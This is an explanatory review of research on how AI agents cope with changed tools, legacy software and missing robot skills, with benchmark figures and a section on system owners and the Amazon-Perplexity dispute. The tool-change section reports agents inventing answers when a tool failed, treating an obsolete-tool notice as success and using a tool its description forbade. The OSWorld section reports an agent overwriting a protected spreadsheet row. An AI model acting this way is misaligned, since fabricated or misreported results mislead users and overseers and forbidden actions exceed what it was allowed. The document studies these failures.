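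Training on five designs raised Qwen-3 4B's score on the sixth, which it had never seen, from 23.0% to 29.7%. The reasoning version did not improve (29.5% before, 27.9% after). The five-design copies also had about five times as many demonstrations as the single-design copies, and Ishmam and Marino found that success kept rising as they added more, so some of the improvement may come from the number of demonstrations rather than the variety of designs. Quantity is less likely to explain the losses, since training on few demonstrations would normally produce a small gain.

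With training on all six designs, Qwen-3 4B rose from 20.4% to 37.7% overall and Llama-3.1 8B from 0.7% to 27.0%. Variety alone did not produce these gains. When Qwen copied only the teacher's actions, it scored 18.5% on the same six designs, slightly worse than before training, and apparently learned very little about why the teacher had taken those actions. Adding the teacher's reasoning raised the score to 27.4%, and adding the teacher's notes and plans as well raised it to 37.7%.

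The order of training also mattered. Models that learned design 6 and then design 1 got worse at design 6. A company that trained a small agent further on its own old software might make the agent worse at everything else.

All these models are small, with four to twelve billion parameters, and the strongest agents were trained on far more software. But transfer was also partial for the 397-billion-parameter model in *CUA-Gym*, which gained much more on familiar kinds of desktop program than on websites that were new to it.

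### Giving a tool a new name

A new website design changes many things at once, but in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the names of the actions an agent could take. They kept the description of each action, so an agent that read the instructions had everything it needed. In one set of tests they replaced each name with a meaningful alternative, and in the other with a meaningless symbol.

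One of the test environments was WebShop, a simulated shop that agents use through two actions, `search` and `click`. AgentLM-14b, a model fine-tuned on recordings of successful attempts at such tasks, scored 61.2 with the original action names, but only 4.4 and 3.1 with two sets of new names. GPT-3.5, which didn't have this fine-tuning, scored slightly higher with the new names than with the originals. GPT-5-mini was an exception among the models without this fine-tuning, as its score fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with one set of new names.

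Gu and colleagues also compared models before and after fine-tuning. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Qwen3-8B scored 46 with the original action names before fine-tuning, and 47 and 52 in two versions with new names. Fine-tuning raised the first score to 51 but lowered the other two to 36.5 and 37.5. In many other environments, the fine-tuned agents scored lower when the names changed but still beat the same models without fine-tuning, so they had learned something useful besides the names. When they failed, they often kept using the old action names.

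*One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) explains why training produces this habit. An agent that always practises with `update_supplier` can choose the function by reading its description or by recognising its name. Both methods lead to the same call and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour reading the description.

Their remedy is to show the model each task with two lists of tools and to penalise it for choosing differently. The second list has new names in a new order, and each tool has an inferior "twin" whose description says, for example, that it is slow or out of date. In simplified form, training minimises

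task loss + *λ* · Σₐ *p′*(*a*) ln[*p′*(*a*) / *p*(*a*)]

where *p*(*a*) is the probability that the model picks tool *a* from the first list, *p′*(*a*) is the probability that it picks the equivalent tool from the second, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. If the model picks the right tool 90% of the time from the first list and 50% from the second, with one wrong tool getting the rest each time, the sum is about 0.51. If the probabilities match, it is zero.

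Tajdini and colleagues tried this on AgentLM-7B. Before training, its WebShop score fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when they renamed `search` and `click` to `find` and `press`. After training, it scored 76.0 with the new names. The trained model still scored zero when they swapped the names so that each suggested the other action. To deal with misleading names, they also use an adapter that gives the model neutral names, such as `function_01`, in place of all the originals.

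Newer models seem to depend less on names even without this remedy. In another test, Tajdini and colleagues added a cheaper or faster equivalent of the correct tool under an unfamiliar name, and the user's request said that cost or speed mattered. Qwen2.5-3B made the right call 24.2% of the time, while the newer Qwen3.5-4B, which is close in size, did so 83.1% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the older model's score to only 29.3%, and the full remedy raised it to 53.6%. But on longer customer-service conversations, Qwen3.5-4B did better with ordinary training than with the remedy, whether or not the tools had changed.

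### When a tool changes what it does

Real software updates can also change what a function does, what it needs first and what it returns. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. They altered the tools once both versions were nearly perfect on a set of simple tool tasks.

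In one test, a tool kept its familiar name, but its description was changed to forbid using it. In another, calling a tool returned a notice that it was obsolete, along with the name of its replacement. The agent trained by imitation often used the forbidden tool, and sometimes treated the notice as a successful result. The agent trained by reinforcement learning handled both tests better. This is encouraging for the strongest models, because their developers use a lot of reinforcement learning.

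Both agents did badly when Lv and colleagues reversed the order in which two tools had to run. The documentation stated the new order, but the agents tended to follow the one they had practised. This could matter in old business software, where the order of steps can be arbitrary. For example, a clerk may have to close an accounting period before opening a record.

Both agents also did badly when an essential tool stopped working and there was no substitute. The imitation-trained agent ignored the error message and gave an answer anyway. The other agent said the tool seemed unavailable, then made up an answer. Every task in training had a solution, and neither agent had learned to stop.

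Lv and colleagues then added disturbed examples, including renamed tools, unexpected replies and dead ends, to the imitation data. With these making up 30% of the data, the drop in score on the forbidden-tool test shrank from 50.4 points to 4.1, and the agent reported failure in 99.6% of the hopeless cases, up from 0.2%. Reversing the order of the tools still lowered its score by 9.8 points, compared with 28.0 before. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) explains that the idea comes from robotics, where robots trained in a simulator practise with varied textures, masses and friction so that real-world conditions are less likely to fall outside the range they trained on.

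Other tests suggest that some changes do much more harm than others. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which covers 15,456 altered single-step tasks, found that agents with high scores on unaltered tools often did badly on altered ones, and that changes to what a tool returned were especially damaging. Removing tools can be harmless. *TabAgent* (2026) describes a small program that picks the most relevant tools for an agent from a long list. Its accuracy rose from 0.793 to 0.846 when half of the irrelevant tools were removed. Replacing tool names with synonyms cut its accuracy by 43 points, but only because the program lost its record of how often each tool had been useful. Transferring that record to the new names eliminated the loss.

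An agent can therefore learn a lot about a task and still fail because one familiar detail has changed. These tests mostly used small models, many of them fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks, and the problem is probably worst in such models.

### An expenses claim through an old portal

*OSWorld 2.0* offers more evidence on larger models. The median of its 108 workflows takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and the June 2026 version included a workflow that uses a legacy reimbursement portal.

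The agent has to submit an expenses claim. It reads the company's guidelines to find the right account codes, then collects receipts and tickets from an email account and matches them with charges on a bank's website. The expenses portal also requires employee details that appear only in an earlier claim. While the agent works, a new email can arrive that changes what it should claim, and it can resolve one inconsistency in the evidence only by asking the user.

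Claude Opus 4.7 entered much of the evidence into the portal through the GUI but got details of the daily allowance and the attachments wrong. Its main difficulty was keeping track of the claim's details over a long task, and the old-fashioned form seems to have been a minor obstacle at most.

The same pattern appeared more widely across the benchmark. Agents were weakest when they had to recover unstated information, track many items, reconcile conflicting sources or respond to changes partway through a task. In a purchasing task, a chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was reading another request, and a later message changed the budget again. Agents tended to stick with their first decision, and they spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing mistakes.

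Even so, the interface probably contributed to some of these failures. *OSWorld 2.0* counts the missing employee details as "hidden state", which the agent had to find because the portal didn't supply them. An API that returned the employee's record would have removed that step, though it would not have made the agent notice the new email. In a hotel-booking task, a pop-up kept moving while the agent decided where to click, so the click landed where the close button had been. A person closes such a window without thinking. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents.

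Models also used the same software differently. In an analysis of one run per model, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the GUI. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row when it should have added new ones. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals. On the first view in particular, one would expect an agent with long practice in code to edit the file directly, which was a mistake here. But GPT-5.5 also had the fewest runs with a score of zero, so working this way often helped.

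### Scores since June

The best strict score on OSWorld 2.0 has roughly doubled since the benchmark appeared, although the tests have changed too. The table combines results from Steel.dev with figures from Anthropic's launch table, which the software company Vellum reproduces.

| Model | Strict | Partial | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's designers |
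| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, in its own harness |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.1% | 72.9% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

Claude Opus 5's strict score is eight points higher in Anthropic's test than in Snorkel's. That is about four times the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's table. Anthropic's earlier partial scores, 70.6% for Opus 5 and 66.1% for Fable 5, were five to seven points below those in its later table. The models had not changed, so the difference must come from the tasks, the grading, the settings or chance.

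A new release of the benchmark in August also changed some tasks and grading. As of early September, the official leaderboard had last been updated on 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). As a result, no single list shows how all these models did on the same test.

Other developers' results are even harder to compare. Steel.dev lists 70.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 69.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both slightly below the score OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. All three are partial scores on the tasks that run offline, and Google's is the best of three runs.

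Some of the improvement is nevertheless real. Anthropic lists computer use among the areas where Fable 5.1 improved most over Fable 5. Its table, which presumably scores both models the same way, shows a rise of 5.6 points in tasks completed in full. The detailed failure analysis covers only the models available in June, and later models may fail for different reasons. The best agents' scores, near 78% with partial credit and near 42% for tasks completed in full, suggest that they complete most of a long task but still usually leave something wrong.

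### Specialist programs

OSWorld 2.0 also includes professional programs for design, music, video and science. In one task, agents had to build a support bracket in FreeCAD from an engineering drawing. They read the dimensions and produced something that looked like the bracket, but the geometry was wrong because they had not kept track of which measurement belonged to which feature. GPT-5.4 completed nearly half of Zhou and colleagues' much shorter tasks in FreeCAD and a similar program, so the task's length may have been part of the problem.

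Agents sometimes copied how a result looked but left out the structure that would let a professional change a detail without starting again. When asked for an animated "Morph" transition in the presentation program WPS, GPT-5.5 made a series of rendered pictures instead. In a video-editing task, it matched the target video's appearance but not its editable timeline.

The agents seem to have failed as much from not knowing the program's files and working methods as from trouble with clicking. A manual, or practice on similar projects, might have helped. But specialist work did not seem much harder than the rest of the benchmark. GPT-5.5 earned partial scores of 51.2% on tasks that need visual or spatial precision and 47.0% on image, video, audio and 3D editing, compared with 49.5% overall. Opus 4.7 scored about 44% on both, some five points below its average. The two categories also include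 ordinary software, so they are only a rough measure of specialist skill.

### What these tests leave out

TimeWarp's old pages and OSWorld 2.0's reimbursement portal are modern reconstructions that run on websites or Linux desktops. They respond quickly, and researchers can reset them after a mistake. They have little in common with a mainframe terminal, a desktop client for the business system SAP or an accounting program used through a remote desktop, so results from them are only indirect evidence of how agents would perform on such systems.

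A mainframe terminal could be easier or harder for an agent to use than the old pages in TimeWarp. It displays text in fixed positions, and an agent that can read this text directly would avoid most of the trouble that TimeWarp's agents had with old pages as images. But it would have to know which function key saves a record and what a four-letter transaction code does. Public training data may cover the standard commands, but probably not the codes that a company added itself. An agent that looks up unfamiliar codes could manage with good documentation, while one that relies on habit might press the key that saves a record in a different program.

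A remote desktop also removes the readable text. Without it, the oldest web design became the hardest for the small Qwen model to use. The strongest models have far better vision, but their best results come from programs that they or their developers could practise on. A company is unlikely to let an agent make thousands of practice mistakes in its live accounts.

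## Do agents that plan with ready-made robot skills cope without them?

A robot skill is an embodied agent's equivalent of a tool API. One call, such as `open_drawer("middle")`, makes the robot find the handle, grip it and pull. But an engineer has to write or train each skill, and a robot in an ordinary kitchen will soon need one that nobody has prepared. The agent must then use more basic actions, as an office agent does when it has only the screen.

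### Three ways to open a drawer

When a ready-made skill exists, a language model only has to call it at the right time. To put a spoon away, for example, the model must call the skill for opening the drawer first, but it doesn't have to locate the handle.

Without the skill, the model can write a program from simpler functions. The program takes a picture with a camera that also measures depth, and asks an image model to outline the handle. It then converts the handle's place in the picture into a place in the room. For the sideways direction, the conversion is

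*x* = (*u* − *c*) · *z* / *f*

where *u* is the handle's column in the image, *c* the central column, *z* the measured depth and *f* the camera's focal length in pixels. If *f* is 600, a handle 60 pixels right of centre and 0.8 metres away is 8 cm to the right. An outline that is off by 10 pixels puts the gripper 1.3 cm off, which may be enough to miss a narrow handle. Finally, the program calculates the joint angles that bring the gripper to the handle, closes it and moves it back in a straight line.

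A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands itself, in short bursts, without using any such functions. It learns to do this from demonstrations.

A drawer slides along one line, so it may jam if the robot pulls at an angle. A good drawer skill can also detect the resistance and adjust, while a simple program keeps pulling.

### Replacing skills with simpler functions

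In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models the same seven simulated jobs, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and inserting a peg, under four conditions. In the first, the models had high-level functions and the exact position of every object. In the second, the functions had to find the objects in camera images. The third replaced the high-level functions with simpler ones for tasks such as outlining an object or calculating joint angles, and included examples of their use. The fourth left out the examples. The models wrote one program per attempt, with 100 attempts at each job in each condition.

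Average success fell with each change. In the fourth condition, the best models succeeded just over 30% of the time, according to the project's web page, *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*. Seven of the researchers wrote programs using the same functions, and these averaged 88.5%. So the functions were sufficient for most of the work, and the models lacked skill in combining them. The comparison favors the researchers, however, because they could run and correct their programs beforehand, and they spent two to three weeks on each of the hardest tasks.

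Weaker models gained the most from high-level functions, partly because their low-level programs often crashed. Similarly, among coding agents, the strongest models gained the least from richer tools.

The models recovered much of the loss when they got feedback on what their program had done and could write another. With several tries and the simpler functions, Gemini 3 Pro did better than with high-level functions and one try, and about as well as with high-level functions and several tries. Written descriptions of what had changed in the scene helped, but adding raw camera images lowered success. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because models have had little practice in combining code with pictures of physical work.

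Fu and colleagues then built a system, CaP-Agent0, that also collected nine useful functions from successful programs and combined suggestions from three models. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that it averaged 68.3% on the seven jobs. In *RHO*, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search for good programs in advance. This approach reached 70.0% on jobs from the same simulator, with no corrections during the job. So a coding agent can rebuild a good part of a missing skill library, much as other agents write wrappers for office software.

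However, even the simpler functions in these tests handled much of the task, including an image model that outlines objects and a planner that proposes grasps. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the accuracy of such functions limits how well the agent can perform, because the agent can change only how it combines them. The agent's programs also tend to use what the functions return without checking it. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, the image model often outlined a can of tomato sauce when the program was meant to find alphabet soup.

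Grant and colleagues removed skills from a different kind of system, in which a language model arranges existing skills into a plan. They cut the library from more than 30 skills to five basic actions: move to a point, move a set distance, grasp, release and wait. Successes fell only from 464 to 424 out of 600 attempts, and the losses were in the group of tasks that includes drawers and a stove knob. With the five actions, the robot stacked blocks in all 10 attempts but failed to wipe a surface in all 20. Wiping requires steady pressure over a whole area, and Grant and colleagues conclude that the software that executes the plan has to provide it. The robot lacked an action for this, so a better planner would probably not have helped.

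Skills can also supply information. *StateSkill-Agent* (2026) tested a small Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-9B, on simulated tabletop tasks. The model completed 15.3% of the tasks without a skill library, 68.4% with one, and 70.9% after further training. Without the library, the agent assumed that a failed grasp had succeeded, moved its empty gripper to the target and opened it. This resembles the silent failures of screen agents.

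*EmbodiedBench* (2025) found that models did well on high-level household tasks but struggled with low-level manipulation. Both the tasks and the available actions differed, so the gap can't be attributed to missing skills alone. Removing the camera images reduced performance by 40 to 70% on low-level tasks but hardly affected it on high-level ones. Planning with ready-made skills evidently required little visual information, so high scores on those tasks are weak evidence that a model can guide a gripper.

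Training may make agents rely more on skills. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, could use both skills and basic actions during reinforcement learning. The share of skills in its median attempt rose from 41.1% to 77.7%. The model came to prefer skills, but it may still have been able to use the basic actions. The change is consistent with agents learning to rely on whatever makes success easiest.

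### Controlling the robot without a skill library

Newer agents need ready-made functions less. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight coding agents access to the sensors and controls of simulated robots and let them choose their own method. An agent could send movement commands one burst at a time, write a control program, or train a model to do the job. The exam has 1,156 tasks on 47 kinds of robot, and the main results cover 456 of the harder ones.

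In the standard setting, an agent sees only what the robot's sensors report and usually cannot start again. In the privileged setting, it can read the exact state of the simulator and restart as often as it likes before submitting an answer. GPT-6 Astra completed 77% of 391 tasks in the privileged setting but only 30% of the same tasks in the standard one. Wang and colleagues then gave some of the missing help back:

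| What GPT-6 Astra had | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited restarts | 53% |
| Sensors, exact state and restarts | 68% |
| Full privileged setting | 77% |

(The first row comes from a separate run, so it differs slightly from the 30% above.)

Astra could therefore find movements that worked for most of these tasks without a skill library, given good information and enough attempts. Restarts helped more than exact information. But Astra found these solutions by repeated trial, which is different from knowing how to do the task the first time. With a ready-made skill, an engineer has already worked through the failed attempts, as Fu and colleagues' researchers did during those two to three weeks.

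The difference between the settings was largest for precise work. Among attempts that reached the step of assembling parts, 34% failed at it in the privileged setting and 80% in the standard one. For placing an object, the failure rates were 23% and 35%. In one standard attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 held the front guard of a fan at least 36 degrees off the correct angle, when the fit allowed an error of only 5 degrees, and pushing harder moved the whole fan.

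Knowing the exact positions of objects hardly helped Astra with precise steps. When it retried tasks that it had failed at a precise step, it completed 19% with no extra help, 21% with exact positions and 36% with restarts. This suggests that the difficulty was more in controlling the movement than in vision.

In the exam, the strongest agents fail most of these hard tasks when they have one chance and only the robot's sensors. The exam never gives agents a skill library, so it does not measure how much having one changes their performance. All tests were in simulation, with one attempt per agent and setting.

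Agents still struggle to complete whole household jobs. The exam includes tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of simulated household activities. All eight agents failed to prepare a lunch box in the standard setting, although the three strongest each packed three or four of the foods. In another task, the robot controlled by Claude Opus 5.5 fell over while carrying in the milk. Single steps are easier. In two shorter BEHAVIOR tasks, Fu and colleagues' CaP-Agent0 picked up a radio in 56% of 25 attempts and a drinks can in 72%, at least as often as the researchers' own programs.

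### When objects or the camera move

VLA models need no skill library, but many depend heavily on the scenes they were trained on. Several score above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. A harder version, LIBERO-PRO, swaps the positions of objects or changes the instruction. In Fu and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-PRO, the VLA models OpenVLA and π0 averaged 0%, and the newer π0.5 about 13%. CaP-Agent0, which had no training on the tasks, averaged 18%.

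This is probably because the models learn where to move as well as what to do. Grant and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers copied a VLA model's internal activity from one task into another, and the robot then followed the path of the first task. A program that looks up the handle's position each time it runs should not have this problem.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes one aspect of the scene at a time. The table compares OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, with the newer model in *ΔWAM* (2026).

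| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 56.4% | 60.9% |
| Robot's starting position | 31.9% | 96.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Background | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Layout of objects | 74.2% | 58.4% |
| All test cases, including image noise | 69.6% | 87.8% |

The newer model is much better overall, but it still fails about 40% of the time when the camera or the objects move. A model with a high average can have even worse weaknesses. The model presented in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scored 88.1% on noisy images, beating 13 others, but only 9.8% when the camera moved.

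Systems that look for the objects again and check their own work now do far better on LIBERO-PRO. Grant and colleagues' system, which uses skills, reached 74.4% without practising on the tasks. They cite another agent, OpenRUA, which reached 91.8%, also without practice, but could take up to four hours per attempt with the simulator paused. Grant and colleagues' system also had depth images and the exact position of each camera, which the VLA models did not.

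Objects can also move during a job. When Grant and colleagues shifted the target by 10 cm in the middle of an attempt, a fixed plan succeeded in only 3 of 150 trials because the robot lost track of where to carry it out. The same plan succeeded in 88 when the robot could find the object again and repeat the failed step.

### A computer-use agent in four competitions

Aggarwal and Welleck argue that a computer-use agent can treat a robot or a simulated room as just another program. They built four applications that show a scene on screen and offer buttons for acting in it. One agent design, running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, used all four. They entered this agent in competitions at ECCV 2026, a computer-vision conference, without tuning it for any competition.

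In VLNVerse, an agent must follow directions through a building, and in DialNav it must find a place by talking to a guide. In OpenSUN3D, it marks the part of a scanned room, such as a drawer handle, that someone would use for an action. In MeViSv2-Text, it marks objects in a video from a description of their movement. The last two columns come from a separate comparison on validation tasks, in which the agent used the same operations through buttons or an API.

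| Competition | Place | Official score | Best other entry | API | GUI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D | 1st | 25.9 | 21.5 | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| MeViSv2-Text | 2nd | 86.7 | 90.8 | 95.8 | 94.6 |
| DialNav | 3rd | 65.3 | not given | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| VLNVerse | 6th | 87.3 | 90.7 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

The navigation scores are the percentage of attempts that ended at the right place, which VLNVerse defines as within three metres of the target. The OpenSUN3D score measures how well the marked regions match the correct ones. The MeViSv2 score combines how accurate the outlines are with how well the agent can tell when no object fits the description. These scores are good for an agent that nobody had adapted to the competitions.

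The results support Aggarwal and Welleck's inference that skills learned on software "already carry over to embodied tasks" when the skills are finding things, exploring and correcting a choice. But their applications handled most of the lower-level work. In VLNVerse, the agent pressed a key and the software moved the viewpoint by a set distance. In DialNav, it clicked on numbered exits. To mark a drawer handle, the agent clicked on it, and a specialised model turned the click into a region. Another model, trained on the same collection of scenes, proposed candidates. In the video task, a third model outlined the objects and followed them from frame to frame.

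The competitions therefore show that the agent is skilled at using a supplied interface, but they give little evidence of how it would do without one. The comparison of GUI and API has the same limit, because both versions relied on the supplied functions. The competitions also didn't require the agent to touch anything, and marking a drawer's handle correctly is only the first part of opening it.

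Aggarwal and Welleck removed more of this help in a further experiment. They trained an ordinary vision-language model, the nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, to control two simulated robot arms in a gift-box setting, and trained π0.5 on the same 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks. π0.5 has a dedicated component for producing continuous movements, whereas Qwen3.5 wrote its actions as plain text, much as a computer-use agent writes the coordinates of a click. On 1,000 new arrangements, Qwen3.5 succeeded in 56% of attempts and π0.5 in 59%, a difference that could be due to chance.

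This is stronger evidence than the competitions, because the model controlled the arms without an application that provided ready-made operations. It suggests that a general model can learn the lowest layer without special machinery. It does not show that practice with screens replaces practice with robots, since Qwen3.5 learned from demonstrations of the same two tasks. Aggarwal and Welleck call the experiment preliminary and expect that robots with many more motors, such as humanoids, would need a more compact format than plain text.

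### Contact, time and damage

They argue more broadly that robotics can go through the same three phases in which agents learned to use screens. The comparison is weakest for physical work that has no close counterpart in software.

A robot's gripper can touch a handle at the right point and still pull too hard or at the wrong angle, whereas a click only has to land on the button. Wang and colleagues found that, of the steps they reached, agents failed 66% of those that change a material, such as wiping, 45% of those that move the robot's body, and 20% of those that work a mechanism, such as a door. These rates combine the privileged and standard settings, and the tasks and robots differed between categories. The 20% failure rate for mechanisms is still encouraging compared with Fu and colleagues' results from LIBERO-PRO, where CaP-Agent0 never opened the middle drawer of a cabinet in 100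 attempts and the best VLA model opened it in 4% of attempts at one version of the task.

Unlike most software, the physical world keeps changing while an agent thinks. Wang and colleagues tested agents on 54 tasks in a simulation that either paused while the agent was thinking or kept running. Without the pause, GPT-6 Astra's successes fell from 23 to 17, Claude Opus 5.5's from 10 to 4, and Gemini 4 Argon's from 15 to 5. Gemini 3 Pro took 7 to 24 seconds to write a cube-stacking program in Fu and colleagues' tests, while π0 produces a burst of movements in about 73 milliseconds.

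Agents can get around the delay by building a faster layer. When the simulation kept running, they used a program in 97% of the attempts that Wang and colleagues sampled. In a football match between humanoid robots, Astra lost 3–13 with a hand-written walking program. With a graphics processor and training software, it trained a walking model and won 10–8. The two versions differed in other ways, but only agents that had trained a model won in either the standard or the real-time setting. A strong agent can sometimes build a skill it lacks if it has the equipment and a simulator to practise in.

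Practice on a real robot is slow. Zhu and Cai note that physical systems add problems such as sensing errors, inaccurate movement, wear and consequences that can't be undone. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), which has coding agents develop programs for real robots, treats the burden of physical trials as a central problem. It uses demonstrations and simulation to reduce the number of trials, and the finished programs run without the agent.

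Grant and colleagues' robots completed 165 of 220 real trials (75%) on a fixed set of tasks, using skills adjusted for each robot. One pair of arms folded a sleeve in 15 of 20 trials but completed all three folds in only 6. If each fold succeeded 75% of the time, we would expect all three to succeed in about 8 trials, so most of the drop from 15 to 6 could come from errors accumulating across the folds.

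An agent that misfolds a shirt can unfold it and start again, but some mistakes end the task. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the three strongest agents each put the first of three batteries in a bin, then tipped the robot over on the way to the second. The simulator could stand the robot up again for the next test, so an agent that has practised only in simulation may have had little reason to learn to avoid such a fall.

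## Will owners adapt their systems, or let agents in?

Whether an agent can update a supplier's address also depends on two decisions that its developer doesn't make: whether to build an interface for agents, and whether to let agents use the existing one. A company might let an agent click through its old accounting program but refuse to pay for an API. SAP, whose software runs the accounts of many large companies, offers APIs but restricts which agents may call them.

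The decision to adapt a system and the decision to let agents in may also belong to different people. A company that bought an accounting program controls its own computers and its staff's logins, but the program's maker controls the code and the licence. On a shopping website, one firm controls nearly everything except the customer's browser. Often, then, someone other than the person who wants to use an agent can refuse it.

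### Reasons to leave a working system alone

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies which old systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the 69 systems they named on 16 attributes, including age, supplier support and security risk. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) lists the 11 that scored highest. They are 23 to 60 years old, with a median age of 41. Eight use outdated programming languages, four have unsupported hardware or software, and seven have known security weaknesses.

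GAO picked these systems because they were the worst, so they don't show how common the problem is. The UK government's *State of Digital Government Review* (2025) estimates that 28% of central departments' systems were legacy systems in 2024.

To add a function like `update_supplier` to such a system, a programmer has to find out everything that happens when a clerk presses Save, which may include undocumented checks and overnight jobs. The agency may have lost the source code, or the people who understood it. Both of the Treasury systems on GAO's list are written in COBOL and assembly language, and fewer and fewer people can maintain such code.

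A mistake in the change could also stop the whole system. Typing in addresses by hand is slow, but an outage in a tax system could delay payments to many people. The manager who approved the change would probably get far more blame for an outage than credit for faster data entry.

Larger projects to modernise old systems have a poor record. Of ten critical systems GAO singled out in 2019, agencies had finished modernising three by February 2025. They expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or longer, and had no date for the last. Of the 11 systems on the newer list, only three had complete plans, and two had no plan, including the oldest, a 60-year-old system at the Department of Defense. GAO's *Federal Efforts to Update Old IT Are Years Behind Schedule* examined 16 critical projects, most of them meant to replace or modernise legacy systems, and found many at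 high risk of security problems, technical trouble or overspending.

Replacing a system is much harder than adding a wrapper, so this record probably makes building an agent interface look riskier than it is. It is better evidence of how slowly owners act. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, and agencies have typically reported spending about 80% of that on operating and maintaining existing IT. "We've been kicking this can down the road," Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's work on IT, said in a GAO podcast.

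Some changes need outside approval. In the United States, the maker of a medical device cleared by the Food and Drug Administration must apply for a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Letting an agent read the log of an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, might not require a new clearance, but letting it change the rate very likely would. The maker would pay for the testing and the application and might be liable if a patient were harmed, while the hospital's nurses would save time. The maker has little reason to add this function unless hospitals will pay more for it.

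Leaving a system alone has drawbacks too. The Environmental Protection Agency's system on the GAO list has security weaknesses that the agency can't fix without modernising it. If an owner must rebuild a system anyway, adding an agent interface increases the cost and risk only a little. Owners have the strongest case for leaving an old system alone when it is secure and somebody still knows how to maintain it.

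### A worked example

An owner who cares only about money should adapt a system if

tasks per year × saving per task × years > build cost + outage probability × loss from an outage

Suppose, using invented figures, that staff carry out 20,000 tasks a year, that an agent interface would save $2 on each, and that the owner expects to use it for three years. The interface would save $120,000. Building it would cost $80,000, and an outage would cost $10 million. If the change has a 1% chance of causing an outage, the expected loss is $100,000 and the total cost is $180,000, so the owner should leave the system alone. If the chance is 0.2%, the expected loss is $20,000 and the total cost is $100,000, so the owner should go ahead.

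| Assumptions | Gain | Expected cost | Adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% outage risk | $120,000 | $180,000 | No |
| 0.2% outage risk | $120,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| 1% risk, build cost cut to $20,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 | Break-even |
| 0.2% risk, saving of $0.50 per task | $30,000 | $100,000 | No |

With the original figures, the break-even risk is 0.4%. Hardly anyone could say whether the true risk for a 40-year-old system is above or below that. An owner who can't tell will probably refuse, and may be right to. Engineers can still lower the risk without measuring it, for instance by testing the interface on a copy of the system. They could also make the interface read-only, but then agents couldn't use it to update an address.

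The calculation assumes the owner receives the whole gain. If half of it goes to suppliers, who spend less time on the phone about late payments, the owner's share falls to $60,000. The owner should then refuse even at a 0.2% risk, although the owner and suppliers together would be $20,000 better off if the work went ahead.

A fee could close that gap. Tham and colleagues, who built the shared index of websites' internal calls, propose that site owners who opt in could charge for each call an agent makes. But they point out that an agent will pay only if its total fees are less than the cost of finding its own way through the site with a browser, including waiting, computing and failed attempts. The most an owner can charge therefore falls as screen agents improve.

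### Amazon and the shopping agents

If an agent can already use a system through its screen, the owner only has to decide whether to allow it. The best-known dispute over such access concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page.

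Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon complained that Comet used customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself, and said it could not tell Comet's activity from a person's.

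Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. A district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and that the court took "whoever" to mean a person. The court regarded Comet's assistant as a tool. Only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers, so in the court's view it was the user who accessed them.

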